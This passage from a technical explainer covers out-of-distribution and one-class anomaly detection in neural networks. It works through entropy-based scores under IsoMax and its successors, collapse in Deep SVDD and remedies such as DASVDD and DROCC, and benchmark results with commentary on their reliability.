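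The scale of 10 comes from experiments with networks trained on SVHN. With a scale of 1, the entropy of the probabilities was low, as with an ordinary classifier, although using distances already improved detection somewhat. The entropy was intermediate with a scale of 3 and close to the maximum, ln N, with a scale of 10. Detection improved at each step and then levelled off, at about the same scale for the other datasets and networks. Letting the network learn the scale made little difference. A builder can check the scale without any OOD data by measuring whether the average entropy on in-distribution images is close to ln N.

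A few other details affect the results:

- **Starting values.** All prototypes start at zero. The usual random starting values made detection performance fluctuate.
- **Order of calculation.** Software libraries usually combine the softmax and the logarithm in one function. Macêdo and colleagues got better detection by computing them one after the other, although the two ways are mathematically equivalent. A builder who uses the standard function may therefore not reproduce their figures.
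- **Type of distance.** IsoMax uses the ordinary Euclidean distance, not its square. Adding an entropic scale to an ordinary final layer, or to one based on the angles between vectors, reduced accuracy and made detection unstable.
- **Label smoothing.** This common technique trains a classifier towards slightly less than full certainty. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 it raised the share of OOD images flagged from 53.3% to 70.7% with the ordinary loss, but lowered it from 84.1% to 60.3% with IsoMax.

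### Does the loss or the score make the difference?

Macêdo and colleagues tested the effect of IsoMax, which changes the training, separately from that of entropy, which changes the score. They trained two standard image classifiers, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They trained each once with the ordinary softmax loss and once with IsoMax, and scored every test image by both top probability and entropy. They tested each network on three sets of OOD images, including LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, which gave 18 combinations of architecture, training set and OOD set.

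The table gives TNR@TPR95, the percentage of OOD images flagged, for some of the DenseNet combinations.

| Trained on | OOD images | Softmax, top probability | Softmax, entropy | IsoMax, top probability | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.2 | 33.2 | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 55.8 | 59.8 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.6 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 23.4 |
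| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 19.4 | 23.7 | 42.4 | 49.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 94.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the loss. With CIFAR-10 against SVHN, switching from top probability to entropy adds 1 point for an ordinary classifier, and switching to IsoMax without changing the score adds 32.3. Doing both adds 44.8, more than the two gains combined. Entropy therefore helps much more after IsoMax training, when the probabilities of all the classes are large enough to affect it. IsoMax hardly changed accuracy. The DenseNet classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with IsoMax and 95.4% with the ordinary loss, and 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images with either.

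CIFAR-100 against SVHN is the exception. After IsoMax training, entropy flagged fewer house numbers than top probability did, 23.4% against 27.5% for the DenseNet and 20.2% against 22.5% for the ResNet. For the DenseNet, entropy also flagged fewer than it did with an ordinary classifier. Yet entropy had a higher AUROC than top probability for both networks (88.6% against 86.3% for the DenseNet).

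Entropy therefore ordered more pairs of images correctly but did worse at this threshold. Top probability is the better choice here for someone who has to accept 95% of familiar inputs, but both detectors miss more than 70% of unfamiliar ones, so neither is likely to be good enough.

IsoMax also helped with text. Macêdo and colleagues trained a small network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and tested it with film reviews, restaurant reviews and image captions. With the threshold set to accept 90% of newsgroup posts, IsoMax with entropy as the score wrongly accepted 22.7% of the film reviews, compared with 34.9% for an ordinary classifier with its top probability as the score. For the captions, the rate fell only from 47.2% to 44.5%.

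The image tests omit the hard case of telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the detector spots house numbers and scenes among photographs of objects than of how well it spots a new kind of object.

### Comparison with slower detectors

Macêdo and colleagues also compared IsoMax with a more elaborate version of the Mahalanobis detector than the one Li and colleagues used. This version combines distances from several layers of the network and alters each image slightly before scoring it. The builder has to tune its settings on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the classifier.

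The Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than IsoMax in 13 of the 18 combinations. Its lead was at most 1 point with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but larger with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 (for example, 97.0% against 92.6% on Tiny-ImageNet). With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, IsoMax had the higher AUROC on all three test sets, including 93.2% against 82.3% on LSUN.

The extra accuracy takes time because the detector alters each image, which requires running the network forwards, then backwards, then forwards again. With a DenseNet on a graphics processor, this took about 39 milliseconds per image, whereas IsoMax needed about 12 for classification and detection together. On an ordinary processor, the times were about 242 and 19 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for a system that checks a few scans a day, but it could rule out the slower detector in a car.

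The comparison between IsoMax and another detector, ODIN, depends heavily on tuning. ODIN alters each image slightly and divides the logits by a temperature. When Macêdo and colleagues used results for ODIN tuned on adversarial examples, IsoMax had the higher AUROC in all 18 combinations. They concluded that the entropic scale works much better than temperature calibration.

In the longer version of the paper, however, they tuned ODIN on OOD images. An ordinary classifier with ODIN then beat IsoMax alone in three of six combinations of network and training set. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it flagged 64.4% of OOD images, against 45.1% for IsoMax. Builders often won't have OOD images to tune on, so the first comparison is fairer to IsoMax, but the second shows how much detection it can give up by not using them. The same type of network flagged 83.1% when it used both methods.

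### Far from every prototype, but with low entropy

Although IsoMax computes its logits from distances, its entropy doesn't measure how far an input is from the known classes. Suppose two classes have prototypes at (0,0) and (4,0). An input whose embedding is at (0,0) has distances of 0 and 4, and one at (−20,0) has distances of 20 and 24. The difference is 4 in both cases, so both inputs have a top probability of 0.982 and an entropy of 0.09 nats. The detector therefore gives them the same score, even though the second input is five times as far from the nearest prototype as the prototypes are from each other.

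This happens because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The input at (−20,0) is a worst case, since no input has a lower entropy. The difference between an input's distances to two prototypes can't exceed the distance between the prototypes, which is 4 here, and this input reaches that limit.

In this example, entropy depends more on an input's direction than on its distance. An input at (0,20) is as far from the first prototype as the one at (−20,0), but its distances to the two prototypes are 20 and 20.4, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. An input at (2,0), halfway between the prototypes, has the maximum entropy of 0.69, although it is close to both. The detector would flag it before either of the distant inputs, which illustrates Li and colleagues' point that entropy measures uncertainty about the label.

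Using the distance to the nearest prototype as the anomaly score worked badly when Macêdo and Ludermir tried it on networks trained with IsoMax. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, entropy flagged 84.2% of OOD images on average and the minimum distance flagged 0.9%. The minimum distance did worse than a random score, which would flag 5% at the threshold used.

This happens because adding the same amount to all of an image's distances doesn't change the IsoMax loss either. Training therefore encourages an embedding to be closer to its own prototype than to the others, however far away that prototype is. In these networks, familiar images did not end up closer to the prototypes than unfamiliar ones.

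### IsoMax+ and DisMax

To make the minimum distance usable, Macêdo and Ludermir changed the loss. Their version, IsoMax+, divides every embedding and every prototype by its own length, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two points on such a sphere is at most 2, which would restrict the logits, so the network also learns a single number $d_s$ that multiplies all the distances:

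$$d_j = |d_s| \left\lVert \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert} - \frac{p_j}{\lVert p_j\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Training still uses the entropic scale of 10. The prototypes now start at random values, because a vector of length zero has no direction. After training, the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest prototype. It leaves out $d_s$, which is the same for every input and so can't affect the ranking. The classifier already finds the nearest prototype to predict a class, so the score takes no extra computation.

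The table shows the average TNR@TPR95 of each combination for DenseNets.

| Loss | Score | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoMax | Entropy | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IsoMax | Minimum distance | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| IsoMax+ | Entropy | 89.3% | 63.7% |
| IsoMax+ | Minimum distance | 94.6% | 80.6% |

The new loss improves detection even when the score is still entropy, and the new score improves it further. Without training on outliers, IsoMax+ with the minimum distance did at least as well as an ordinary classifier with outlier exposure, which flagged 94.4% for CIFAR-10 and 36.4% for CIFAR-100. IsoMax+ did less well with a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, flagging 43.9%. Classification accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary loss.

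IsoMax+ measures distance on the unit sphere, so its score depends only on direction. If θ is the angle between an embedding and a prototype, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos θ. This removes one blind spot, since with a prototype at (1,0), an embedding at (−20,0) now gets the highest possible distance from it. But it adds another, since an embedding at (20,0) gets a distance of zero, the same as a perfect example of the class.

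Macêdo and Ludermir regard the length of an embedding as a nuisance, because short embeddings tend to have high entropy in the original IsoMax. Other researchers have used it as a signal. The Objectosphere loss, as Macêdo and colleagues describe it, trains a network to give outliers short embeddings and familiar images longer ones. Someone building a detector can compare embedding lengths for familiar and unfamiliar test images before deciding whether to discard the lengths.

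In his doctoral thesis, Macêdo (2022), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, took the approach a step further with DisMax, the distinction maximization loss. It makes four changes:

- Each logit depends on the distances to all the prototypes, not only to the prototype of its own class.
- Training includes combined images, for which the network should divide its probability among the classes they contain.
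- The score combines the largest logit, the average logit and the entropy.
- A temperature adjustment after training makes the probabilities more realistic.

The third change directly addresses the problem with the two prototypes. Adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change the entropy, but it does change the largest logit and the average, so an input far from all the prototypes can now be told apart from a familiar one. The fourth change addresses the underconfidence that IsoMax is designed to produce, but it adds a setting to adjust after training, which the original IsoMax avoided.

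### How much the results vary between runs

Networks trained on the same data with the same settings still differ, because training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the images. These differences can greatly affect how well entropy works as a detector. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 five times with each of six losses, and used entropy to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. With ordinary cross-entropy, the AUROC averaged 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Two runs with the same settings would therefore typically differ by several points, which is as large as the gain many papers report for a new method. In some runs, the classifiers labelled SVHN's house numbers with high confidence, which removed most of the difference in entropy between the two datasets.

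Their own loss, GenCE, compares the probability of the correct class for one image with the probabilities that the network gives that class for all images in the same training batch B:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GenCE}} = -\ln\frac{p_{y}(x)}{\sum_{x'\in B} p_{y}(x')}$$

A network can't reduce this loss by raising its probability for "frog" on every image, because the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow together. It has to raise the probability on images of frogs relative to other images. With this loss, the average AUROC rose to 94.9% and the standard deviation fell to 1.3.

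Zhan and colleagues credit the comparison within the batch, and argue that a classifier can hardly be confident about an unfamiliar image relative to the rest of a batch. But the batches contain only training images, and the classifier scores each test image by itself, so any such effect on house numbers must be indirect. Their other results also suggest that the comparison isn't essential for stability. The Brier loss, which penalises the squared difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, makes no comparison within the batch, yet it had an average AUROC of 93.8% and a standard deviation of only 0.5.

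GenCE also helped much less on the harder test, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, where it improved the AUROC only from 86.2% to 87.2%. In both tests, entropy beat top probability by less than 1 point with every loss. This supports the finding of Macêdo and colleagues that entropy adds little unless the training is designed for it.

Published results disagree on how stable IsoMax is. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, Macêdo and colleagues report that entropy flagged 77.1% of the house numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over five runs. Macêdo and Ludermir report a similar average for the same loss, network and datasets, 78.6%, but a standard deviation of 9.0 points. It is safer to plan for the larger standard deviation, especially as it is closer to what Zhan and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers. IsoMax+ with the minimum distance was steadier,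 averaging 97.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

These figures for IsoMax and IsoMax+ come from the researchers who developed the two losses. Before relying on either loss, anyone building a detector should train several networks on their own data, check the worst run as well as the average, and consult large comparisons of training methods where they exist.

### A different kind of entropy

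Papers on OOD detection also apply the entropy formula to quantities other than class probabilities. In *Catalyst*, for example, Hassan and colleagues work with the step just before the embedding in a convolutional network, a type of network that scans an image for many visual features. For each feature, the network produces a small grid of numbers, called activations, that show how strongly it detected the feature at each position. It then averages each grid into one number of the embedding, which discards the information about position.

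To get the entropy of a grid, Hassan and colleagues divide each activation by the grid's total and apply the entropy formula to the resulting shares. For a 7 by 7 grid, the entropy is 0 if the feature appears at only one position, and ln 49, or 3.89 nats, if it is equally strong everywhere. The calculation doesn't involve the classes. It also differs from the entropy of the distribution of embeddings, which describes a set of inputs rather than a single one. Familiar images tended to have lower entropy, meaning their features were more concentrated.

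Hassan and colleagues summed the entropies of all the grids to get a score. They compared it with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Unlike predictive entropy, the energy score changes when all the logits rise by the same amount. On small images, the summed entropy cut the average FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted, from 35.5% to 11.2% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and from 70.2% to 48.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

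On ImageNet the advantage mostly disappeared. Hassan and colleagues tested four networks, and the entropy of the grids still had a lower FPR95 than energy on three of them, though on one of those, a ResNet-50, the difference was only 56.7% against 57.5%. On the fourth, a DenseNet, entropy was worse, at 53.1% against 50.7%. They describe this as a collapse, which is too strong. The clearer finding is that entropy had a higher FPR95 than the other three grid statistics (the mean, the standard deviation and the maximum) on every network.

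Of the four statistics, the mean was by far the worst with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 64.6%, but the best with the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at 39.4%. A statistic chosen from the CIFAR-10 results would therefore have been the wrong one for ImageNet. The IsoMax and IsoMax+ results above may not hold for larger images either, because they come from CIFAR and SVHN, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

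The average over test sets also hides a large difference between kinds of image. With the ResNet-50, the entropy of the grids missed 21.8% of the close-ups of surfaces in Textures, while energy missed 52.3%. Entropy did worse on the scene photographs in Places, missing 81.4% against 65.4% for energy. A surface pattern fills the whole picture, so its features are likely to be spread across the grid, whereas a scene can contain separate objects in different places, as an ordinary ImageNet photograph does. A good result on Textures is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch unfamiliar objects or scenes.

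## Training a one-class Deep SVDD detector and preventing collapse

Deep SVDD scores an input by its embedding's distance from a fixed centre, so it works even with only one class, where entropy-based detectors don't. The network learns to bring the embeddings of normal inputs close to the centre, but it can do this by giving every input the same embedding, which makes the scores useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on Deep SVDD has gone into preventing it.

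### The smallest sphere around the data

Deep SVDD builds on support vector data description (SVDD), which David Tax and Robert Duin published in 2004. SVDD finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training data and flags any input outside it. Raw data is rarely spherical, so SVDD first maps each input x to a point φ(x) in another space. It uses a kernel, a function that returns the inner product of two inputs' points without computing the points.

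For n training inputs, SVDD chooses the centre c and radius R that solve

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0$$

Here ξᵢ is the amount by which an input's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², or zero if the input is inside the sphere. The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, determines how heavily SVDD penalises inputs outside the sphere.

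SVDD takes a lot of computation on large datasets because its kernel compares every pair of training inputs. One class of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, which give a manageable 25 million pairs, but the 1.2 million images of ImageNet would give 1.4 trillion. Ruff and colleagues add that SVDD has to keep some training data in memory to score new inputs, and that the builder usually has to design features by hand.

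### The two Deep SVDD losses

Ruff and colleagues replaced the kernel with a neural network f, which learns its own features while it shrinks the sphere. Their soft-boundary loss keeps the radius:

$$\min_{R,\,W}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\max\{0,\;\lVert f(x_i)-c\rVert^2-R^2\}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W_\ell\rVert^2$$

W is the network's weights, and $W_\ell$ is the weights of layer ℓ. The last term, weight decay, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength.

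To see how ν affects the radius, suppose ten training inputs have squared distances of 1, 2, 3, …, 10 from the centre, and ν is 0.25. The loss is then R² plus a penalty of 1/(0.25 × 10) = 0.4 for each unit by which an input's squared distance exceeds R². Lowering R² from 10 to 9 reduces the first term by 1 and adds 0.4 to the penalty, because one input is now outside the sphere. Lowering it to 8 reduces the first term by another 1 and adds 0.8 to the penalty. Lowering it to 7 would add 1.2 to the penalty, more than the reduction of 1, so the loss is lowest at R² = 8, with two inputs outside the sphere and a third on its surface.

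In general, ν is an upper limit on the share of training inputs outside the sphere (20% here) and a lower limit on the share outside or on its surface (30% here). Someone who suspects that 1% of the training data is faulty can therefore set ν to 0.01. These limits apply only to the training inputs, so the detector may flag a larger share of new normal inputs.

The one-class loss has no radius and simply minimises the average squared distance:

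$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert f(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W_\ell\rVert^2$$

This version pulls every training input towards the centre, and pulls hardest on the most distant ones. It therefore suits clean training data, whereas the soft-boundary version can leave a few anomalies outside. Both versions use the same anomaly score:

$$s(x)=\lVert f(x)-c\rVert^2$$

In the soft-boundary version, subtracting R² from the score gives inputs outside the sphere positive scores without changing the ranking or the AUROC. Scoring a new input takes one pass through the network and requires no stored training data.

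Ruff and colleagues trained their detectors in four steps:

1. **Pretrain an autoencoder on the normal data.** An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into an embedding, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from it. They trained theirs for 350 epochs (passes through the training data), then discarded the decoder and kept the encoder as the starting point for f.
2. **Fix the centre.** They ran normal training images through the encoder once and used the average embedding as c. Other non-zero centres gave similar results, but training was faster and steadier with this one.
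3. **Minimise the loss by gradient descent.** They trained for another 250 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and later 0.00001. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights.
4. **Update the radius, in the soft-boundary version only.** They held R fixed while training the network for five epochs, calculated the best R for the new embeddings, and repeated the cycle.

### Collapse in a network with one weight

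Consider a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, a centre at 1, and three normal training inputs at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. With w = 0.5, their embeddings are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the average squared distance from the centre is 0.007. An input at 6 has an embedding of 3 and a score of (3 − 1)² = 4. The normal inputs score at most 0.01, so the detector easily separates them from the input at 6.

If the network also learns a constant b, called a bias, then f(x) = wx + b. With w = 0 and b = 1, every input has an embedding of 1 and a score of 0. The loss is also 0, which is lower than before, so training favours this useless network over the useful one.

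Ruff and colleagues prove three propositions about when such solutions exist, and each leads to a rule for designing the network.

The first rule is to fix the centre at a nonzero point before training. If training could move the centre, it could set both w and c to zero, and every score would be zero even without a bias. Fixing the centre at zero has the same problem, because w = 0 maps every input to zero. In a larger network, if any single coordinate of the centre is close to zero, the network can nearly match it for every input by setting the weights for that coordinate to zero.

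The network also can't have bias terms, because even one hidden layer with a bias is enough to allow collapse. If that layer's weights are all zero, its output is the same for every input, and the later layers can map this constant to the centre. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, usually includes a learned shift that works like a bias, so a builder should switch off the shift too.

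The remaining rule is that the activation function, which each layer applies to its outputs, should be unbounded. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is bounded and levels off at 1 for large z. If f(x) is the sigmoid of wx and w = 10, inputs at 2 and 6 both have embeddings of almost exactly 1, so both score about 0. The network has produced a constant without a bias. This can happen whenever some feature has the same sign for all inputs, which is common when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend ReLU and similar functions, which have no upper limit. Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, mistakenly reverse the rule, saying that activation functions should be bounded.

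The three rules remove the easiest ways for the network to collapse, but collapse is still possible. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles its embedding, so the network can't give every input the same non-zero embedding. It can still give nearly the same one to all the images it is likely to receive, especially if preprocessing has made their brightness and contrast similar. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), standard Deep SVDD networks that followed the rules still collapsed when the learning rate was too high.

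### The original experiments

Ruff and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. In a separate test, they trained on 780 photographs of German stop signs, then tested on 270 ordinary ones and 20 adversarial ones.

They compared Deep SVDD with five other methods:

- **Kernel SVDD**, with a Gaussian kernel.
- **Kernel density estimation**, which estimates how common inputs like the new one are in the training data.
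- **Isolation forest**, which splits the data at random and flags inputs that become separated after few splits.
- **An autoencoder**, which flags inputs that it reconstructs badly.
- **AnoGAN**, which flags images that a generative network can't reproduce.

The table gives AUROCs in percent. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they are averages over the ten classes.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Stop signs |
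|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVDD | 91.3 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| Kernel density estimation | 86.9 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| Isolation forest | 92.3 | 55.5 | 73.8 |
| Autoencoder | 89.7 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| AnoGAN | 91.3 | 61.8 | Did not converge |
| Deep SVDD, soft-boundary | 93.5 | 63.3 | 77.8 |
| Deep SVDD, one-class | 94.8 | 64.8 | 80.3 |

Deep SVDD was clearly better on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it only equalled the kernel methods. The comparison slightly favoured kernel SVDD, because Ruff and colleagues tuned it on a tenth of the test images. Results varied by class. One-class Deep SVDD got 50.8% with birds as the normal class, about the same as guessing, and 75.9% with ships. The kernel methods did best on deer, frogs and trucks, whose photographs tend to share an overall layout or colour.

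On the stop signs, Deep SVDD beat the autoencoder by 1.2 points. This difference is too small to matter, given that the test had only 20 adversarial images and the standard deviations were about 3 points over ten runs. The highest-scoring signs also included some that were badly cropped or photographed from odd angles, which were not the attacks the test was meant to catch.

The one-class version did slightly better than the soft-boundary version in all three tests, perhaps because the training data was clean.

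These results are now mainly of historical interest. Chong and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-18, but Deep SVDD still reached only 67.9% on CIFAR-10. A one-class support vector machine, a close relative of kernel SVDD, got 75.3% with features from the same pretrained network, so training towards a centre may have discarded useful features. Izhak Golan and Ran El-Yaniv got 87.2% by training a network to recognise which of 72 geometric transformations an image had undergone. Miyai and colleagues report that results with CLIP have since reached 99% on this kind of test.

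### Penalties for collapse

Chong and colleagues tried to prevent collapse with two alternative penalties, so that the network could keep its biases.

The variance penalty applies when the embeddings in a training batch become too similar. It equals max{0, d − V}, where V is the variance of the embeddings, averaged over their coordinates, and d is a threshold. In the one-weight example, the three inputs have a variance of 0.04, so their embeddings have a variance of 0.04w². With d = 0.0025, the penalty applies once w falls below 0.25.

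The threshold is hard to choose. Chong and colleagues found that a fixed threshold could prevent collapse but severely hindered feature learning. They therefore started it at 0.1 and divided it by ten every three epochs. After 15 epochs it is one millionth and hardly constrains the network.

The noise penalty adds a layer that predicts a set of binary labels for each input. The labels are random and change at every training step. A collapsed network can do as well as any other on this task, because the best prediction is always a probability of 0.5 for each answer. Chong and colleagues expected the penalty to keep the embeddings from collapsing in any one direction, but any benefit must come from the random disturbance it adds during training.

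They also adjusted the weight of the penalty during training so that its contribution tended towards half of the Deep SVDD loss. That loss approaches zero as a network collapses, so the weighted penalty does too. This may help explain why networks with either penalty still collapsed at high learning rates.

The table compares AUROCs for the one-class version. In the stroke and shuffled-block tests, all undamaged images count as normal, and the anomalies are copies with random brush strokes or rearranged blocks. VOC2012 contains photographs of everyday objects, and WikiArt contains paintings.

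| Test | Deep SVDD | With biases, no penalty | With biases, noise penalty | With biases, variance penalty | Geometric transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one normal class | 67.9 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 67.6 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, strokes | 85.7 | 85.1 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 73.7 |
| VOC2012, thick strokes | 70.2 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| WikiArt, thick strokes | 84.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 78.5 | 69.2 |
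| VOC2012, 8 × 8 shuffled blocks | 80.6 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 79.4 | 87.4 |

The noise penalty never made Deep SVDD worse in these tests, but it usually helped by only about a point. The variance penalty gave the best result on VOC2012 with strokes and the worst of the four Deep SVDD variants on WikiArt. Networks with biases and no penalty did about as well as the standard bias-free ones, and better on VOC2012 with strokes. At a low learning rate, biases did not cause collapse, and removing them did little harm.

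The learning rate mattered more than either penalty. On the VOC2012 shuffled blocks, soft-boundary Deep SVDD got 76.1% at a rate of 0.001, 67.3% at 0.01 and 58.0% at 0.1. (Most layers used a tenth of these rates.) Even these figures are from the best epoch before the collapse, which Chong and colleagues chose using labelled anomalies. Without such labels, one would need another way to decide when to stop. The only drawback of a lower learning rate is longer training, so it is the first thing to try.

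### Keeping the decoder

A collapsed embedding contains no information about the input, so a decoder can't reconstruct the input from it. Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, use this to prevent collapse. They keep the autoencoder's decoder g during training and minimise

$$\lVert g(f(x))-x\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert f(x)-c\rVert^2$$

The same sum is also the anomaly score. The network can keep its biases, and the centre can move during training. Hojjati and Armanfard use 90% of each batch to update the network and the rest to update the centre.

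In the one-weight example, if w = 0, the decoder has to reconstruct 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 as the same number, so collapse now increases the reconstruction error. But with w = 0.01, the decoder can multiply the differences by 100 and reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, even though their embeddings lie within 0.002 of the centre. The decoder therefore preserves the information about the input but doesn't stop the distances from shrinking until they contribute almost nothing to the score. In Hojjati and Armanfard's training curves, the reconstruction error dominates the loss after the first few iterations.

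The main drawback of DASVDD is having to choose γ. The paper sets it before training, from the average ratio of the two terms in ten untrained networks. The result ranged from 0.28 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, to 714 for a table of medical records. Setting γ to 1,000 sharply lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 ships. Another drawback is that DASVDD, like other autoencoders, sometimes reconstructs anomalies well.

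DASVDD raised the average AUROC from 94.8% to 97.7% on MNIST, but only from 64.8% to 66.5% on CIFAR-10. A variational autoencoder, which has no sphere, got 96.9% on MNIST, so most of the improvement there may come from reconstruction.

On Fashion-MNIST, Hojjati and Armanfard report 92.6% for DASVDD and 84.8% for Deep SVDD. But *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.3% for Deep SVDD on the same dataset. The size of an improvement can therefore depend on how carefully the researchers trained the baseline.

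### Training on generated anomalies

*DROCC* (deep robust one-class classification; Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) turns the problem into ordinary classification by generating anomalies. It assumes that normal data lies on a low-dimensional surface in input space and that the training data covers this surface well. Most points more than a small distance r from every training example should then be anomalies.

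After a few initial steps on normal data alone, each training step works as follows:

1. Add random noise to a normal example.
2. Change the result by gradient ascent, over several small steps, to make the network as confident as possible that it is normal.
3. Move it, if necessary, so that its distance from the original example is between r and 2r.
4. Train the network to label the original as normal and the altered copy as anomalous.

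A collapsed DROCC network would give training points and generated anomalies the same label, so collapse no longer minimises the loss. DROCC has no centre, and its score comes directly from the classifier's output.

Goyal and colleagues report that DROCC reaches AUROCs of about 97% on MNIST with either 3 or 8 as the normal digit. A method that relied on recognising mirror images got 95.7% for 3 but only 64.6% for 8, which looks much the same when flipped. DROCC doesn't require knowing which transformations suit the data, so it is easier to apply to sound, sensor readings and tables.

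DROCC needs more computation because every step of gradient ascent requires another forward and backward pass through the network. If the distance r is too small, the network learns to reject normal inputs, and if it is too large, real anomalies can fall in the gap between the normal examples and the generated anomalies. To save time, DROCC checks only how far each altered copy is from its original, so the copy may land close to another normal example. Goyal and colleagues limit the damage by reducing the weight of the generated anomalies.

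Tuning can also rely on anomalies, even when the method is meant to need only normal data. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024) trained DROCC only on ordinary particle collisions, but used known signals of new physics in validation to stabilise training and choose the settings.

In Yang, Huang and colleagues' comparison, DROCC beat Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10 by 73.8% to 64.8%, but lost on Fashion-MNIST by 84.3% to 90.3%. Their DROCC figures should be treated with some caution, because they include 100% for nearly every MNIST digit, even 3 and 8, for which Goyal and colleagues report about 97%.

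If real anomalies are available, the builder can use them instead of generated ones. Deep SAD, a semi-supervised extension of Deep SVDD, does this. Yang, Huang and colleagues required labelled anomalies to lie outside a second, larger sphere around the same centre, and reached 83.4% on CIFAR-10. They describe the labelled anomalies as a small set, but used 10% of those available. When one CIFAR-10 class is treated as normal, that is about 4,500 images, nearly as many as the 5,000 normal ones. These anomalies also come from the same nine classes as the test anomalies, so the result gives little evidence of how the method would handle a new kind of anomaly.

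Another way to prevent collapse is to change the architecture. The networks in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025), for example, are invertible, so they can't give two different inputs the same embedding.

### Empty space inside the sphere

A detector can also fail without collapsing. The Deep SVDD loss penalizes distance from the center, but it doesn't require the normal embeddings to fill the sphere. An anomaly whose embedding falls in an empty part of the sphere gets a low anomaly score.

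The one-weight network can show this too. Suppose half the normal inputs are at 1 and half at 3, and the centre is still at 1. The loss is lowest at w = 0.4, which gives embeddings of 0.4 and 1.2 and scores of 0.36 and 0.04. An input at 2.5 has an embedding of 1 and a score of 0. The detector rates it as more normal than any training example, although none of them is near it.

*Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on how this problem gets worse as embeddings get longer. If the coordinates of an embedding are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, its typical distance from the centre is about the square root of the number of coordinates. With two coordinates, 39% of embeddings lie within a distance of 1. With 128, the number Ruff and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the typical distance is 11.3, and at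 least 99% of embeddings are more than 8.9 from the centre. The normal data then resembles a soap bubble, with nearly all of it in a thin shell and almost none near the centre.

An empty middle matters only if anomalies land there. Networks can put them there, even though an embedding placed at random in many dimensions would almost never hit the middle, which takes up a tiny part of the sphere's volume. A linear network, for example, would map the average of all the training images, a blur unlike any of them, to the average of their embeddings. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also found anomalies near the centre in a real dataset of molecules represented as graphs.

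The shape of the sphere can cause a similar problem. Suppose normal embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.3 in another. An embedding 3 units from the centre is ordinary in the first direction and extremely unusual in the second, but Deep SVDD gives both the same score. The Mahalanobis distance would be larger in the second direction.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose two changes, one of which is an extra layer that makes the embeddings' coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal spread, so that a sphere fits the embeddings better. The layer calculates this adjustment from each batch, so a batch must contain at least as many inputs as the embedding has coordinates.

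Their other change replaces the sphere with a shell between two radii. If d is an embedding's distance from the centre, the score is

$$s=(d-r_{\max})(d-r_{\min})$$

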